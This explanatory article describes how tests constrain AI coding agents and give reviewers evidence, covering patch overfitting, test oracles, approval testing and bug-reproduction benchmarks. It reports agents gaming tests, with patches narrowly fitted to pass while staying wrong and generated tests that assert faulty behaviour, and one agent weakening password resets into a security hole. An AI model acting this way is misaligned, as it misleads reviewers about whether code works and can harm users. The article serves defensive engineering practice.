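# Using tests to constrain AI coding agents and make their changes reviewable

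## Coding agents, tests and diffs: the basics

A coding agent is a language model (a program that generates text, including computer code) that works in a loop, reading files, editing code and running commands until it marks the task as done. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and do routine maintenance, and the agents produce changes faster than people can read them. Automated tests, small programs that check other programs, are one of the main ways to control this work. Both the tests and the research on machines that write code to pass them long predate coding agents.

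### The agent's loop and its result

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. When the user types a request, the software around the model puts it into a prompt with general instructions, a list of available tools and a note on the working folder. The model then produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the software runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. The loop ends when the model produces a message to the user instead of another tool call. The main product is usually the code that the agent has changed on the user's machine.

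In this loop, the agent runs tests like any other command. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the documentation for a competing agent, lists what the agent might do when a user asks it to fix failing tests: run the test suite, read the error output, find, read and edit the relevant source files, and run the tests again. The agent uses each result to choose its next step. A failing test can guide the agent more firmly than a sentence in the prompt because the same error comes back after every edit until the code meets the test's expectation or somebody changes the test.

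For ordinary requests, the agent stops when the model judges that it has finished. Anthropic's *Loop engineering* describes the agent as handing back "something it believes works", so a person still has to check the result.

A reviewer mostly works from a diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. By convention, a plus sign marks an added line and a minus sign a removed one, with a few unchanged lines around them for context. The code change itself is called a patch, whether an agent or a person wrote it. To bring a patch into a shared codebase, its author opens a pull request, which is a proposed change with a diff and a description that others review before merging it. The diff shows exactly which lines changed but much less about how the whole program now behaves, so reviewers look to tests for that.

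### What an automated test contains

A test has an input, an action and an expected result. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment based on a programming course in which students had to write a function that returns the median of three numbers. One of the instructor's tests calls the function (the action) with 2, 6 and 8 (the input) and checks that it returns 6 (the expected result). The line of code that compares the actual result with the expected one is called an assertion, and the test fails if the two differ. A codebase's tests are together called its test suite.

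Someone or something has to decide that 6 is the right output, and testing researchers call this source the oracle. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) lists several possible oracles: an existing assertion, a newly written test of the requirement, a reference program, or a human reviewer's judgement. If the oracle is wrong, the test is wrong too. Running more tests does not fix this, because it exercises more of the program's behaviour without confirming that the expected results are right.

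Two groups of tests matter for any change. Fail-to-pass tests should fail before the change and pass after it, which shows that the change did something about the problem. Pass-to-pass tests should pass both before and after, and are meant to catch regressions, where a change breaks behaviour that used to work.

The benchmark *SWE-bench* (2023) relies on this distinction. It has 2,294 tasks from 12 Python codebases, each built from a real issue (a bug report or feature request) and the pull request that resolved it. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026) explains that the benchmark's makers selected pull requests that also changed tests, then ran those tests to confirm that they failed before the developer's patch and passed after it. A model submits its solution as a diff, which the benchmark applies to a snapshot of the codebase, as *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated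 Issue Solving* (2025) describes. According to *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a task counts as resolved only if the tests that reveal the issue pass and the existing regression tests still pass.

Both conditions are necessary. In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench*, Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) let two language models revise their patches against issue tests that the benchmark normally hides. Among the patches that then passed those tests, 13 of 223 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22 of 194 from GPT-4o failed regression tests, meaning they solved the stated problem but broke something else.

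Test-driven development (TDD) turns the fail-to-pass idea into a routine. The developer writes one small test for behaviour the program lacks and runs it to see it fail. If it passes straight away, either the behaviour already exists or the test does not check what the developer intended. The developer then writes just enough code to pass the test, tidies the code while running the suite to make sure everything still passes, and moves on to the next small test. Tests from earlier cycles stay in the suite and become pass-to-pass tests for later ones.

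### Plausible patches and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes the available tests, and correct if it satisfies the requirement on all the inputs the program is supposed to handle. A test suite contains only some of those inputs, so a plausible patch may be incorrect. Research on automated program repair made clear in 2015 how large the gap between plausible and correct patches can be.

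Researchers were building tools that fix bugs without human help well before language models could write usable code. GenProg, one of the best-known tools, started from a buggy program and a suite with at least one failing test. It looked for code that ran during the failing test, deleted pieces of it or inserted pieces copied from elsewhere in the same program, and ran the tests on each variant. Variants that passed more tests were more likely to be kept for the next round, where GenProg recombined and altered them, until one passed every test or time ran out. GenProg's developers reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs. At that time hardly anyone checked whether such fixes were correct. *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts that researchers mostly counted the patches that passed all the tests.

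In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran 414 GenProg patches. Only 110 produced the right outputs even on the test inputs. Most of the others had been accepted because of faults in the checking. For libtiff, an image library, nearly all the test scripts checked only whether the program exited without an error code. For the programming language PHP, the set-up used the patched PHP interpreter to run the script that judged the patch.

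Of the 110 plausible patches, 5 were correct, and these covered only 2 of the 105 bugs. Nearly all the plausible patches (104) amounted to deleting functionality. Typically, the failing test was the only one that used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made the test pass. In one libtiff case, the patches removed a faulty integer overflow check, which reopened a security hole that lets a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do basic things like decompress a non-empty file. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct ones for 3, more than GenProg on both counts.

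Qi and colleagues also tried better tests. They repaired the checking, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and reran GenProg, which produced 13 new patches, all of them wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. The stronger suite kept out wrong patches, but GenProg still could not build or find correct ones. Language models can write a far wider range of code, so this limit applies much less to them, but a wider range also includes more wrong candidates. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) examined two later repair tools and found that wrong patches that passed every test were typically orders of magnitude more common than correct ones. That ratio is specific to those tools and would need to be measured again for present-day agents.

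Smith and colleagues measured the gap differently. They collected 998 buggy versions of six small student programs and gave each program two independent test suites, one written by the instructor from the assignment and one largely generated by a tool from a reference solution. They let the repair tools use one suite and evaluated the patches with the other. A patch had to pass every test in the suite the tool used. When GenProg used the instructor's suite, its median patch passed 75% of the tests in the other suite. Suites that covered more of the program's behaviour led to better patches. When a program already passed most of its tests, a repair was at least as likely to break something as to fix it.

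The reference solutions for these assignments are only 13 to 24 lines long, so the percentages say little about large codebases. What the small size does allow is to follow a failure from start to finish. One student's median function handled every ordering of three different numbers except the one where the first is the largest and the second the smallest. It passed five of the six generated tests. GenProg then produced the following patch, here in the form of a diff:

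```diff
   if ((n1==n2) || (n1==n3) ||
-      (n2<n1 && n1<n3) || (n3<n1 && n1<n2))
+      (n3<n1 && n1<n2))
     return n1;
+  if (n2<n1)
+    return n3;
   if ((n2==n3) || (n1<n2 && n2<n3) ||
       (n3<n2 && n2<n1))
     return n2;
```

With this patch, the function passes all six generated tests. But it returns 8 as the median of 6, 2 and 8, where the student's version correctly returned 6, and it passes five of the instructor's seven tests, down from six. Only one of the generated tests, with inputs 2, 0 and 1, has a second number smaller than the first, and its median is the third number. A function can therefore pass all six tests by returning the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first.

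Language models have also produced patches of this kind. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude for a bug in a Java method that makes a complete copy of a data series. The patch passes all the developers' tests by adding a narrow rule that sidesteps the one failing call, but the copying still does not work as intended. Ahmed and colleagues studied a larger sample, in which the same model wrote both the patch and a test derived from the issue. Of the patches that passed such a generated test, 50 of 229 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 58 of 176 from GPT-4o failed the benchmark's hidden tests. Much stronger models have since replaced both models, and the study did not try to separate poor patches from poor tests, so the figures establish that the problem carried over to language models but not how common it is today.

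### Two jobs for a test

Tests serve two purposes in work with coding agents. They constrain the agent while it works, because it has to revise its code when a test fails, unless it finds a way to game the test. They also give the reviewer, who seldom has time to examine every line, evidence about the finished change. The same test file often serves both purposes, but a test can serve one without the other.

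If an agent misreads an issue, writes a test that fits its misreading and edits the code until the test passes, the test has constrained the agent but is weak evidence that the code is correct, because both share the same mistake. Even a sound test loses some of its value as evidence once the agent has used it to revise the code. According to Wu and colleagues, a test that has influenced the revision of a patch can no longer count as unseen validation, whether the agent saw the test's code, an error message or only repeated pass or fail results. The result still holds for the case the test covers, and the test still belongs in the suite, but passing it is weaker evidence that the code handles other cases. In an experiment by Smith and colleagues, students saw only how many of the instructor's tests their program had passed, never the tests themselves, and their solutions still overfitted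 to those tests.

The opposite case is a test that the agent can neither read nor run until it has finished. Such a test can't keep the work on track, but its result is better evidence because the agent couldn't shape the code around it. A test can also fail at both jobs. The libtiff scripts let wrong patches through, and their results then misled anyone who relied on them.

### An example: splitting a bill

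The function `split_bill(total_cents, people)` divides a restaurant bill among a group. It must return one share per person in whole cents. The shares must sum to the total, and no two may differ by more than one cent. The version below is faulty because it divides with Python's `//` operator, which discards the remainder, and gives everybody the same share. The codebase contains two tests for the function, and both pass.

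```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    return [total_cents // people] * people

def test_four_people():
    assert split_bill(100, 4) == [25, 25, 25, 25]

def test_three_people():
    assert split_bill(90, 3) == [30, 30, 30]
```

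## Before the agent starts: deciding what the tests must say

Both tests for `split_bill` use totals that divide evenly, so neither checks how the function handles a leftover cent. The requirement specifies that when three people split 100 cents, one pays 34 and the others pay 33 each, but it leaves open who pays the extra cent and what the function should do with a group of zero people. Unless somebody decides such questions beforehand, the function's behavior will depend on whatever code the agent writes, and may reach the codebase without anyone having chosen it.

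In *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, a review of 83 studies, Mughal and Bilal (2026) suggest asking what someone would cite to defend each expected result. In their example, the assertion that 1900 is not a leap year looks the same in a test file whether its author took it from the written rule, a second program, the current code's output or a language model's memory. Some of these sources justify the assertion better than others. An expected result copied from the current code can expose a later change but not an existing bug. A second program is a better authority the more independently it was developed, so agreement among several versions by the same model counts for least. Mughal and Bilal base this ranking on argument rather than measured error rates, and they note that a well-tested reference program can be more reliable than a defective specification. In 42 of the 83 studies, the verdict did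 not rest on a specification.

Teams using coding agents have four main ways to decide what the tests must say. A person writes the tests, the agent drafts them for a person to approve, the expected results come from an existing test suite or program, or the agent decides alone. According to *TDD inside the agent loop*, an article in a series by staff at the consultancy Thoughtworks, developers who use TDD with agents mostly leave the whole cycle to the agent.

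### A person writes the tests

The person starts from the requirement, picks inputs and works out each expected result by hand or from a source outside the code, such as a price list. The tests can be written as code or as plain sentences that the agent turns into code. If the agent writes the code, the person should read it. Someone then runs the tests against the unchanged codebase to see them fail, as in any TDD cycle, before the agent starts on the implementation. The developer Simon Willison recommends the same order for work with coding agents in *Red/green TDD*.

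When someone who knows what the program is for decides the expected results before the agent starts, those results come from that person's judgement and can't be copied from the new code, which doesn't exist yet. This takes that person's time. The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues for more automated testing in *Agentic Coding and Agentic Software Testing Go Together*, never adopted test-driven development because writing the tests was too much work.

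People usually go wrong by leaving out cases. If someone writes three examples, the agent's code can satisfy all three and do anything on other inputs, much as GenProg's patch for the median function fitted six correct tests. The person can also write the wrong expected answer, and then the test pushes the agent towards that mistake.

### The agent drafts and a person approves

The agent first reads the requirement, writes a few tests, runs them to show that they fail, and stops. The person checks whether each expected result is the one they want, corrects any that are wrong, and only then lets the agent write the code. This stop is worth enforcing because once the code exists, people are tempted to check the tests against it instead of the requirement.

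It helps if the agent drafts the expected results from the requirement alone. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, had language models produce expected results from written business requirements, without the source code or any sample outputs. These expected results agreed more closely with the requirements than with the programs under test, which is preferable if the program may be faulty.

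Reading a test takes less time than writing one, but agents write many of them. Vaccari (2026), a technical principal at Thoughtworks, argues in the talk *A Harness for Behaviour* that generated tests are even harder to read than generated code. A person who receives sixty generated tests may read the first five and approve the rest unread. The agent alone has then decided what the other fifty-five check, even though a person approved them.

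Asking the user about fewer, better-chosen tests can reduce the reading. TiCoder, a research system from *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), has a model write several candidate programs and several tests, then runs every test on every candidate. It shows the user the highest-ranked test. The user answers "pass" if the test matches what they want, "fail" if it does not, or "undefined" if the program need not handle that input. TiCoder then uses the answer to discard and rank candidates. A test on which the candidates disagree is especially useful because either a "pass" or a "fail" eliminates some of them.

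*Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) describes an earlier version, which improved the accuracy of the first code suggestion on two collections of short programming problems by 22% and 25% after one answer, and by 38% and 54% after five. Models were much weaker then, so the gains would probably be different now. The three possible answers also don't let a user say that a result is acceptable but not required. For example, a user of `split_bill` might accept 100 cents being split among three people as 34, 33 and 33 in any order. If the user answers "pass" to a test with one particular order, that test will reject the others.

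It is still an open question whether a few targeted questions work better than approval of every test. The survey *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025) proposes comparing the two to find out how many interruptions each requires and how many wrong expectations each prevents.

### Approved Scenarios

Ivett Ördög, listed on the speaker directory Sessionize as a technical coach for teams with legacy systems and coding agents, advocates a form of approval that takes less effort to repeat. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes her Approved Scenarios method, in which each application gets its own test runner that displays scenarios in a form a person can easily think about. The person checks a scenario thoroughly once and freezes its expected results. If a later change violates those results, the person has to approve the scenario again.

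Approval testing predates coding agents. In the usual procedure, described in ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing*, somebody checks the program's first output by hand and stores it as approved, and a tool compares all later output with the stored copy. For new work with an agent, the order can be reversed. skills.sh's *bdd with approvals*, a set of instructions for agents, calls for writing the approval file before the implementation, which removes the temptation to approve whatever the program prints.

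A closely related pattern, Augmented Coding Patterns' *Approved Fixtures*, shows the mechanics. Each scenario is a text file with an input and an expected output. A single runner reads all the files, executes the code and regenerates the files with the actual results, so that any difference appears in a diff. Somebody has to check the runner carefully, but only once, and after that a new case costs no more than a look at a new file. For Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules, the file simply draws the board before and after one step. A scenario for the bill splitter could be as short as this:

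```text
Scenario: one cent left over
total_cents: 100
people: 3
shares, in any order: 34, 33, 33
```

Vaccari, who says he copied the approach from Ördög, has the agent build the runner and draft a table of cases, which the person then checks and extends. He keeps the cases as data rather than code so he can easily spot when the agent changes them. An altered expectation shows up as one changed cell in a table, but can be hard to notice among rewritten set-up code in an ordinary test file. The agent may still be able to edit the table or the runner, so the person's approval is only as reliable as the control over those files.

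Even when a table is easy to read, somebody still has to do the arithmetic. In one of Vaccari's examples, if an order brings stock below a safe level, the shop should back-order enough to bring stock up to twice that level. Four of his ten cases follow, with a last column that shows the result of applying the rule literally.

| Starting stock | Ordered | Safe level | Stock after order | Back-order in the table | Back-order by the rule |
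|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 15 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 14 | 5 | 10 | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 | −3 | 20 | 23 |

With 9 units left, a back-order of 20 brings the stock to 29, not 20. Either the rule should read "back-order twice the safe level" or the table is wrong, and an agent working against the table would implement what the table shows. A shop manager could spot this discrepancy in a minute, but it would be much harder to find in test code full of simulated components. Even so, the discrepancy made it into a conference talk. The accounts of Approved Scenarios and similar methods come from practitioners who like the approach, and they give no figures on how many faults it catches.

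### An existing suite or reference program supplies the answers

Sometimes other people have already worked out the expected results. A conformance suite, for example, tests whether different programs implement the same standard. The developer connects it to the new code, and the agent works through the failures. If there is a reference program, a script gives it and the new program the same input and compares their outputs. The reference can be quite different from the program under test. Willison reports that coding agents compared the calculations of Pretext, a library that predicts how tall a paragraph will be on a web page, with measurements from real browsers.

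Four large projects show what agents can do with such material. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Carlini describes an experiment at Anthropic in which agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into machine code. In *How I wrote JustHTML using coding agents*, published on Friendly Bit, Emil Stenström describes building a parser for web pages in Python. Willison reports on Andreas Kling's translation of LibJS, the JavaScript engine of the Ladybird browser, from C++ to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a similar translation of Bun, a set of tools for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust.

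| Project | Source of expected results | Code | Time and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler (Carlini) | Compiler test suites, open-source programs, the GCC compiler | 100,000 lines | Two weeks, just under $20,000 | 99% on most suites; builds Linux 6.9 |
| JustHTML (Friendly Bit) | html5lib-tests, over 8,500 tests | About 3,000 lines | A couple of months of spare time | 100% |
| LibJS (Willison) | The test262 suite and the C++ version | About 25,000 lines | About two weeks | Output identical to the old version's |
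| Bun (Willison) | Bun's own suite, a million assertions | Over a million added lines | 11 days, about $165,000 | In use in Claude Code since June 2026 |

Carlini ran 16 agents in parallel, each in a loop that started a new session whenever the last one ended. Together they ran nearly 2,000 sessions. He put most of his own effort into the tests and the environment around the agents. He concluded that the checker has to be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents solve the wrong problem. He also found that test output should be a few lines long, with the details in a log file, and that agents would spend hours running tests unless they could run a sample of 1% or 10%.

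While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, and all 16 agents hit the same bug and overwrote one another's fixes. Carlini then used GCC, an established compiler, as a reference. A script compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had compiled. If it broke, the script compiled more of those files with GCC to narrow the search. Agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some faults appeared only when the new compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs required another technique.

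Despite its 99% pass rate, the compiler still had many problems. New features and fixes often broke existing ones, even after Carlini had tightened the automatic checks on each change. The programs it compiled ran less efficiently than those GCC compiled with all optimisations turned off. Its output for one start-up stage on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so it calls GCC for that stage. Shape of Code's *investigating an llm generated c compiler* (2026) found that it handled many rare language features but accepted programs it should reject, such as those that do arithmetic on whole data structures or declare the same name twice. Building existing projects could hardly have exposed this, because their code is already valid C.

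The test suite used for JustHTML also left out a quality users might want, speed. Stenström's agent went from passing under 1% of the tests to passing all of them, but the resulting parser was three times slower than html5lib, which was already known for being slow. He threw the code away and had the agent start again, following the logic of a faster parser written in Rust. The second version also passed every test, but it was still too slow until he set up separate speed measurements.

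Stenström then checked which lines the tests ran. He assumed that the tests covered everything important and told the agent to delete the lines they didn't run, which cut one component from 786 lines to 453. Afterwards he worried that he had removed too much, so he had the agent write a fuzzer, a program that generates broken input to try to cause crashes. The agent fixed each crash the fuzzer caused and added a test for it, until the parser got through three million generated pages. Stenström reviewed the code as it went in and made all the commits himself, though he writes that he still doesn't properly know HTML5. With the suite in place, a second implementation took little work. Willison (2025), in *I ported JustHTML from Python to JavaScript with Codex CLI and GPT-5.2*, got a JavaScript version in four and a half hours that passes 9,200 of the suite's tests.

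The two translations had an even stronger reference, the old program. Kling required byte-for-byte identical output and reported no regressions. This requirement also preserves any bugs in the old output, which is sensible in a translation but would be a drawback in a new design. Sumner's report on Bun is also favourable, and he discloses that Anthropic owns Bun, employs him and supplied the model.

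These are favourable cases. People had settled thousands of expected results before the agents started, mostly for other purposes, so an agent's misunderstanding could not affect them. The models had probably also seen C compilers and HTML parsers in training. Stenström recommends choosing a project that already has many tests, and people are more likely to write up successes than failures. A shop that wants a new loyalty discount has no standard to download and no second program to compare with. For most everyday work, somebody has to work out the expected results first. Drew Breunig did this on a small scale with whenwords, which Willison describes as a library with no code. It consists of a specification and a file of tests for phrases such as "3 hours ago", from which an agent writes the library in whatever language the user needs.

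### The agent decides alone

After the user describes a task, the agent can write the code and the tests, run the tests and report that they pass, all without the user's attention. The danger is that the agent derives the tests' expected results from the code the tests are supposed to check.

Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, used 145 pull requests from three large Python projects to measure how often generated tests assert faulty behaviour. They planted small faults in the changed code, keeping only those that the project's own tests missed and that some other test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests from the faulty code and revised each one, for up to six rounds, until it passed and covered the changed lines. Depending on the project, 8% to 17% of the tests asserted the faulty behaviour, so they would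 fail once somebody fixed the code. Only 2.4% to 4.8% exposed the fault, and ordinary test generators would discard those because they fail on the current code. In one case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so a normal call crashed, and the generated test asserted that the call should raise an error.

Tests that assert a fault often keep doing so as the project changes. When Charoosaei and colleagues reapplied the faults to later versions of the projects, 83% to 91% of these tests still asserted a fault at the end of the history studied. A developer who fixes the code then sees a test fail and has to work out whether the code or the test is wrong.

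The set-up was close to a worst case because Haiku is a small model, it had no independent statement of the requirement, and the procedure rewarded passing tests. An agent that writes its tests from an issue before touching the code starts from a better position, although in some sessions in *TDD inside the agent loop*, even tests written first computed their "expected" answer by running the code under test again. Letting the agent decide what the tests should check is reasonable for a throwaway script. It also makes sense before a restructuring that shouldn't change behaviour, since the current behaviour is then the expected result.

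### Where to spend the effort

No one has time to confirm an expected result for every function. Ng rarely asks for extensive tests of front-end code, the part of a program that users see, because a fault there is usually obvious and does little lasting damage. He concentrates on testing back-end code and components that other components build on. His teams have spent a long time finding a bug that corrupted a database record only in rare cases. A fault deep in the software may surface weeks or months later in something built on top of it, when nobody remembers the details. In another case, an agent opened a security hole in the live system by making password resets easier in order to simplify development.

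These are one practitioner's anecdotes, but the reasoning applies widely. A person's attention matters most where a fault would spread, go unnoticed or be hard to undo. That includes permissions, logins, anything that deletes or converts stored data, and anything that handles money, even in small amounts. Users will complain about a misplaced button the same day, but if a bill splitter loses a cent, the shares still look normal and nobody notices until the accounts don't add up. For the same reason, a page that calculates a price deserves more testing than most front-end code. For the layout of a settings page, the agent's own tests and a look at the screen are usually enough.

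### Wording a test as a rule

A good test checks what the requirement specifies and nothing more. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026), a review, uses sorting as its example. A sorted list must be in order and contain the same items as before, and in the review's version the original list must also stay unchanged. A test might also check that two items with equal keys appear in a particular order. If the requirement doesn't specify that order, the test is over-strict and rejects correct code.

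Agents also often tie tests to the code's inner workings by checking which functions it calls. Vaccari's online shop must back-order products that run low at checkout, but the agent's tests checked instead that the program called `checkInventory` for every item in the cart. A program could pass these tests without ordering anything, or fail them while ordering correctly through a function with another name. Vaccari therefore tests from outside, giving the program an input and checking the visible result. A useful check on any proposed test is to ask whether a correct program written in a completely different way would pass it.

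For `split_bill`, an agent might well propose `assert split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]`. A version that gives the extra cent to the last person would fail this test, even though the requirement allows it. The function below instead checks the stated rule for any total and any group of at least one person.

```python
def check_shares(shares, total_cents, people):
    assert len(shares) == people
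    assert all(isinstance(share, int) for share in shares)
    assert sum(shares) == total_cents
    assert max(shares) - min(shares) <= 1
```

Without the last line, a program could pass while charging one person 100 cents and the other two nothing. Only the check on the sum rejects the faulty version's 33, 33 and 33. If the restaurant decides that the first person on the list always pays the extra cent, the order becomes part of the requirement, and the exact list is the better test. Someone still has to decide what should happen for a group of zero people, and should add that decision to both the written requirement and the tests.

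## Fixing a bug: first a test that fails because of it

Suppose a restaurant that uses `split_bill` reports that a table of seven shared a bill of $86.40 and the till ended up two cents short. It is safer for the agent to write a bug-exposing test before it changes the function. Such a test fails because of the bug and passes once the bug is gone. The failure is evidence that the agent has found the reported problem. The test also gives the agent a target, and it stays in the suite to catch the bug if it comes back.

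### The procedure

1. Reproduce the report. Run the program with the reported input and look for the reported symptom. Here `split_bill(8640, 7)` returns seven shares of 1,234 cents, which add up to 8,638.
2. Reduce it to the smallest failing case. Leave out whatever the failure doesn't need, such as the payment page, and try simpler values. `split_bill(100, 3)` returns `[33, 33, 33]`, which adds up to 99. One cent between two people would be smaller still, but 100 cents and three people are easier to picture.
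3. Write the test, taking the expected result from the requirement. The shares must sum to the total, so the answer is 100.
4. Run the test on the unfixed code. If it passes, it doesn't expose the bug.
5. Read the failure message and confirm that it describes the reported problem.
6. Fix the code and leave the test alone. Putting the test and the fix in separate commits makes this easier to check later.
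7. Run the test again. It should now pass.
8. Run the rest of the suite to see whether the fix broke anything else.

The test for the reduced case takes two lines:

```python
def test_shares_sum_to_total():
    assert sum(split_bill(100, 3)) == 100
```

On the unfixed code, the test tool pytest prints the following:

```text
E   assert 99 == 100
E    +  where 99 = sum([33, 33, 33])
E    +    where [33, 33, 33] = split_bill(100, 3)
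```

The message shows that the function ran, what it returned, and that a cent is missing. The agent can now fix the code:

```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    base, extra = divmod(total_cents, people)
    return [base + 1] * extra + [base] * (people - extra)
```

Python's `divmod` returns the quotient and the remainder, here 33 and 1. The function adds each leftover cent to a different person's share, so it returns `[34, 33, 33]`. The shares sum to `base * people + extra`, which equals the total by the definition of a remainder. The new test and the two older ones pass. A group of zero people still causes a division error, and changing that would be a separate decision.

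### Testing the sum or the exact shares

A test that requires exactly `[34, 33, 33]` would also fail on the old code and pass after this fix. But Wu and colleagues point out that going from fail to pass shows only that a test distinguishes those two versions. The exact test is too strict because, unlike the sum test, it would reject a fix that gave the extra cent to someone else.

The exact test isn't much safer against wrong fixes either. This version gives all the leftover cents to the first person:

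```python
def split_bill(total_cents, people):
    base = total_cents // people
    first = total_cents - base * (people - 1)
    return [first] + [base] * (people - 1)
```

It returns `[34, 33, 33]` for 100 cents and three people, so it passes both tests. For the bill in the original report, it charges one person 1,236 cents and the other six 1,234, although no two shares may differ by more than one cent. The reduced case can't reveal this mistake because it leaves only one cent over. It therefore pays to keep the reported input as a second case and to check both with the `check_shares` function from the previous section:

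```python
def test_leftover_cents():
    check_shares(split_bill(100, 3), 100, 3)
    check_shares(split_bill(8640, 7), 8640, 7)
```

### Failing for the wrong reason

A failing test is easy to write, since any error in the test itself will make it fail. The failure message usually shows whether the bug or something else is responsible. The table lists four possible messages from tests of the faulty `split_bill`. A fixture is data or set-up prepared for a test.

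| Cause | Message | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The bug | `assert 99 == 100` | The function ran and lost a cent |
| Import error | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'bills'` | The test never reached the function |
| Bad fixture | `TypeError: unsupported operand type(s) for //: 'str' and 'int'` | The fixture supplied the total as text |
| Wrong expectation | `assert 99 == 1.0` | The function ran, but the test expects dollars |

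A wrong expectation is the hardest to spot because it looks like an ordinary failure and can appear together with the real bug. It helps to work out what the message would be if the bug were fixed. Here it would be `assert 100 == 1.0`, so the test would still fail.

Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, describe a mistake of this kind in a test for ripgrep, a text-search program. ripgrep printed too many lines when a user limited the number of matches and also asked for the lines after each match. The agent's test expected the right three lines, but with line numbers, which the test's command didn't turn on. The test failed on the unfixed code, apparently because of the bug. After the developers' fix, ripgrep printed the right three lines, but the test still failed.

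In another of their cases, the Java library Jackson Databind crashed on a certain type of interface. The agent's test used an existing test helper that accepts only an error message about security. The developers' fix replaced the crash with an ordinary error, which the helper rejected. An agent that trusted either test could change correct code, for example by making ripgrep print line numbers that the user hadn't requested.

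An agent can also break a working test with a later edit. For Ponyc, a compiler, the agent wrote a working test but then defined another test twice, so the test file no longer compiled. For Express, a web framework, it rewrote a working test to satisfy the project's style checker, and the new version no longer exercised the behaviour in the issue. Running the tests on the unfixed code again would have revealed the compile error in Ponyc. It would have helped less with Express, because the rewritten test failed both before and after the fix. Somebody would have had to notice that the edit had changed what the test did.

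*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) sorts 435 unsuccessful tests by cause. Errors in the test environment accounted for 120 and wrong calls to a library for 101, together just over half. In one environment error, the test tool rejected a command-line option it didn't recognise. Another 58 tests checked the wrong value, and only 19 failed because the model misread a requirement. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini, wrote the tests. The older model produced most of the environment errors, so stronger models may fail in different proportions.

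They also tried adding a hint to the issue text, such as a reminder to check every file format the function should return. Seven of 11 hints led to a correct test. The hints worked in all five cases with a wrong input or assertion, but in only two of six with wrong library calls. The people who wrote the hints already knew what had gone wrong, and a second attempt without a hint might also have produced some of the correct tests.

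One of the tools in the study, AssertFlip, avoids many set-up errors by starting with a test that passes. For `split_bill`, that test would check that the shares sum to 99. If it passes on the faulty code, the import, the fixture and the call all work, and only the assertion has to change. With GPT-5-mini, 17% of AssertFlip's tests were unsuccessful, compared with 39% for the general-purpose agent OpenHands. But AssertFlip produced far fewer tests, so OpenHands had more successful ones, 282 to 218.

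### How two benchmarks score bug-exposing tests

SWT-Bench and TDD-Bench Verified measure how well agents write these tests. In both, the agent receives the issue and the old code from a SWE-bench task and submits tests instead of a patch. Each benchmark runs the tests on the old code, applies the developers' fix and runs them again.

In *SWT-Bench* (Mündler, Müller and colleagues, 2024), the agent succeeds on an issue if at least one of its tests goes from failing to passing and none fails after the fix. The benchmark separately reports how many of the fix's changed lines the new tests run. It includes 1,983 Python issues and excludes 311 others, mainly because their results were unreliable. For instance, web requests sometimes failed although nobody had changed the related code.

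*TDD-Bench Verified* (Ahmed, Hirzel and colleagues, 2024) has 449 issues, which people and automatic checks had filtered more strictly. It multiplies two numbers for each issue:

```text
score    = fail_to_pass × coverage

coverage = (deleted lines run in the old code + added lines run in the new code)
           / (all deleted lines + all added lines)
```

`fail_to_pass` is 1 if at least one test fails on the old code and all tests pass on the new code, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all issues, multiplied by 100. The fix for `split_bill` deletes one line and adds two, and any test that calls the function runs all three, so the sum test and the exact test would both get full marks. If the developers' fix had put the extra cent last, the exact test would get zero and the sum test would still get full marks. The score can't detect an over-strict test that happens to agree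 with the developers' fix.

Coverage does reveal some omissions. In one issue, the web framework Django wrongly treated some fields as equal. GPT-4o's test ran 71% of the changed lines, while the developers' test, which also checked how the fields sort, ran 96%.

The benchmarks also differ in which tests they run. According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), TDD-Bench Verified runs only the new tests, while SWT-Bench may run whole test files, though models generally perform similarly on both. The difference can still affect individual results. Kusama and colleagues, who follow SWT-Bench's rules, report that four good tests for Catch2, a C++ testing tool, counted as unsuccessful because they changed the combined output of many tests, which an older test compares with a saved copy.

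### How often agents succeed

Early results were poor, mostly because tests failed for the wrong reason. In the best set-up in *TDD-Bench Verified*, GPT-4o produced tests that failed on the old code for 392 of the 449 issues, but the tests passed after the fix for only 106 of those 392.

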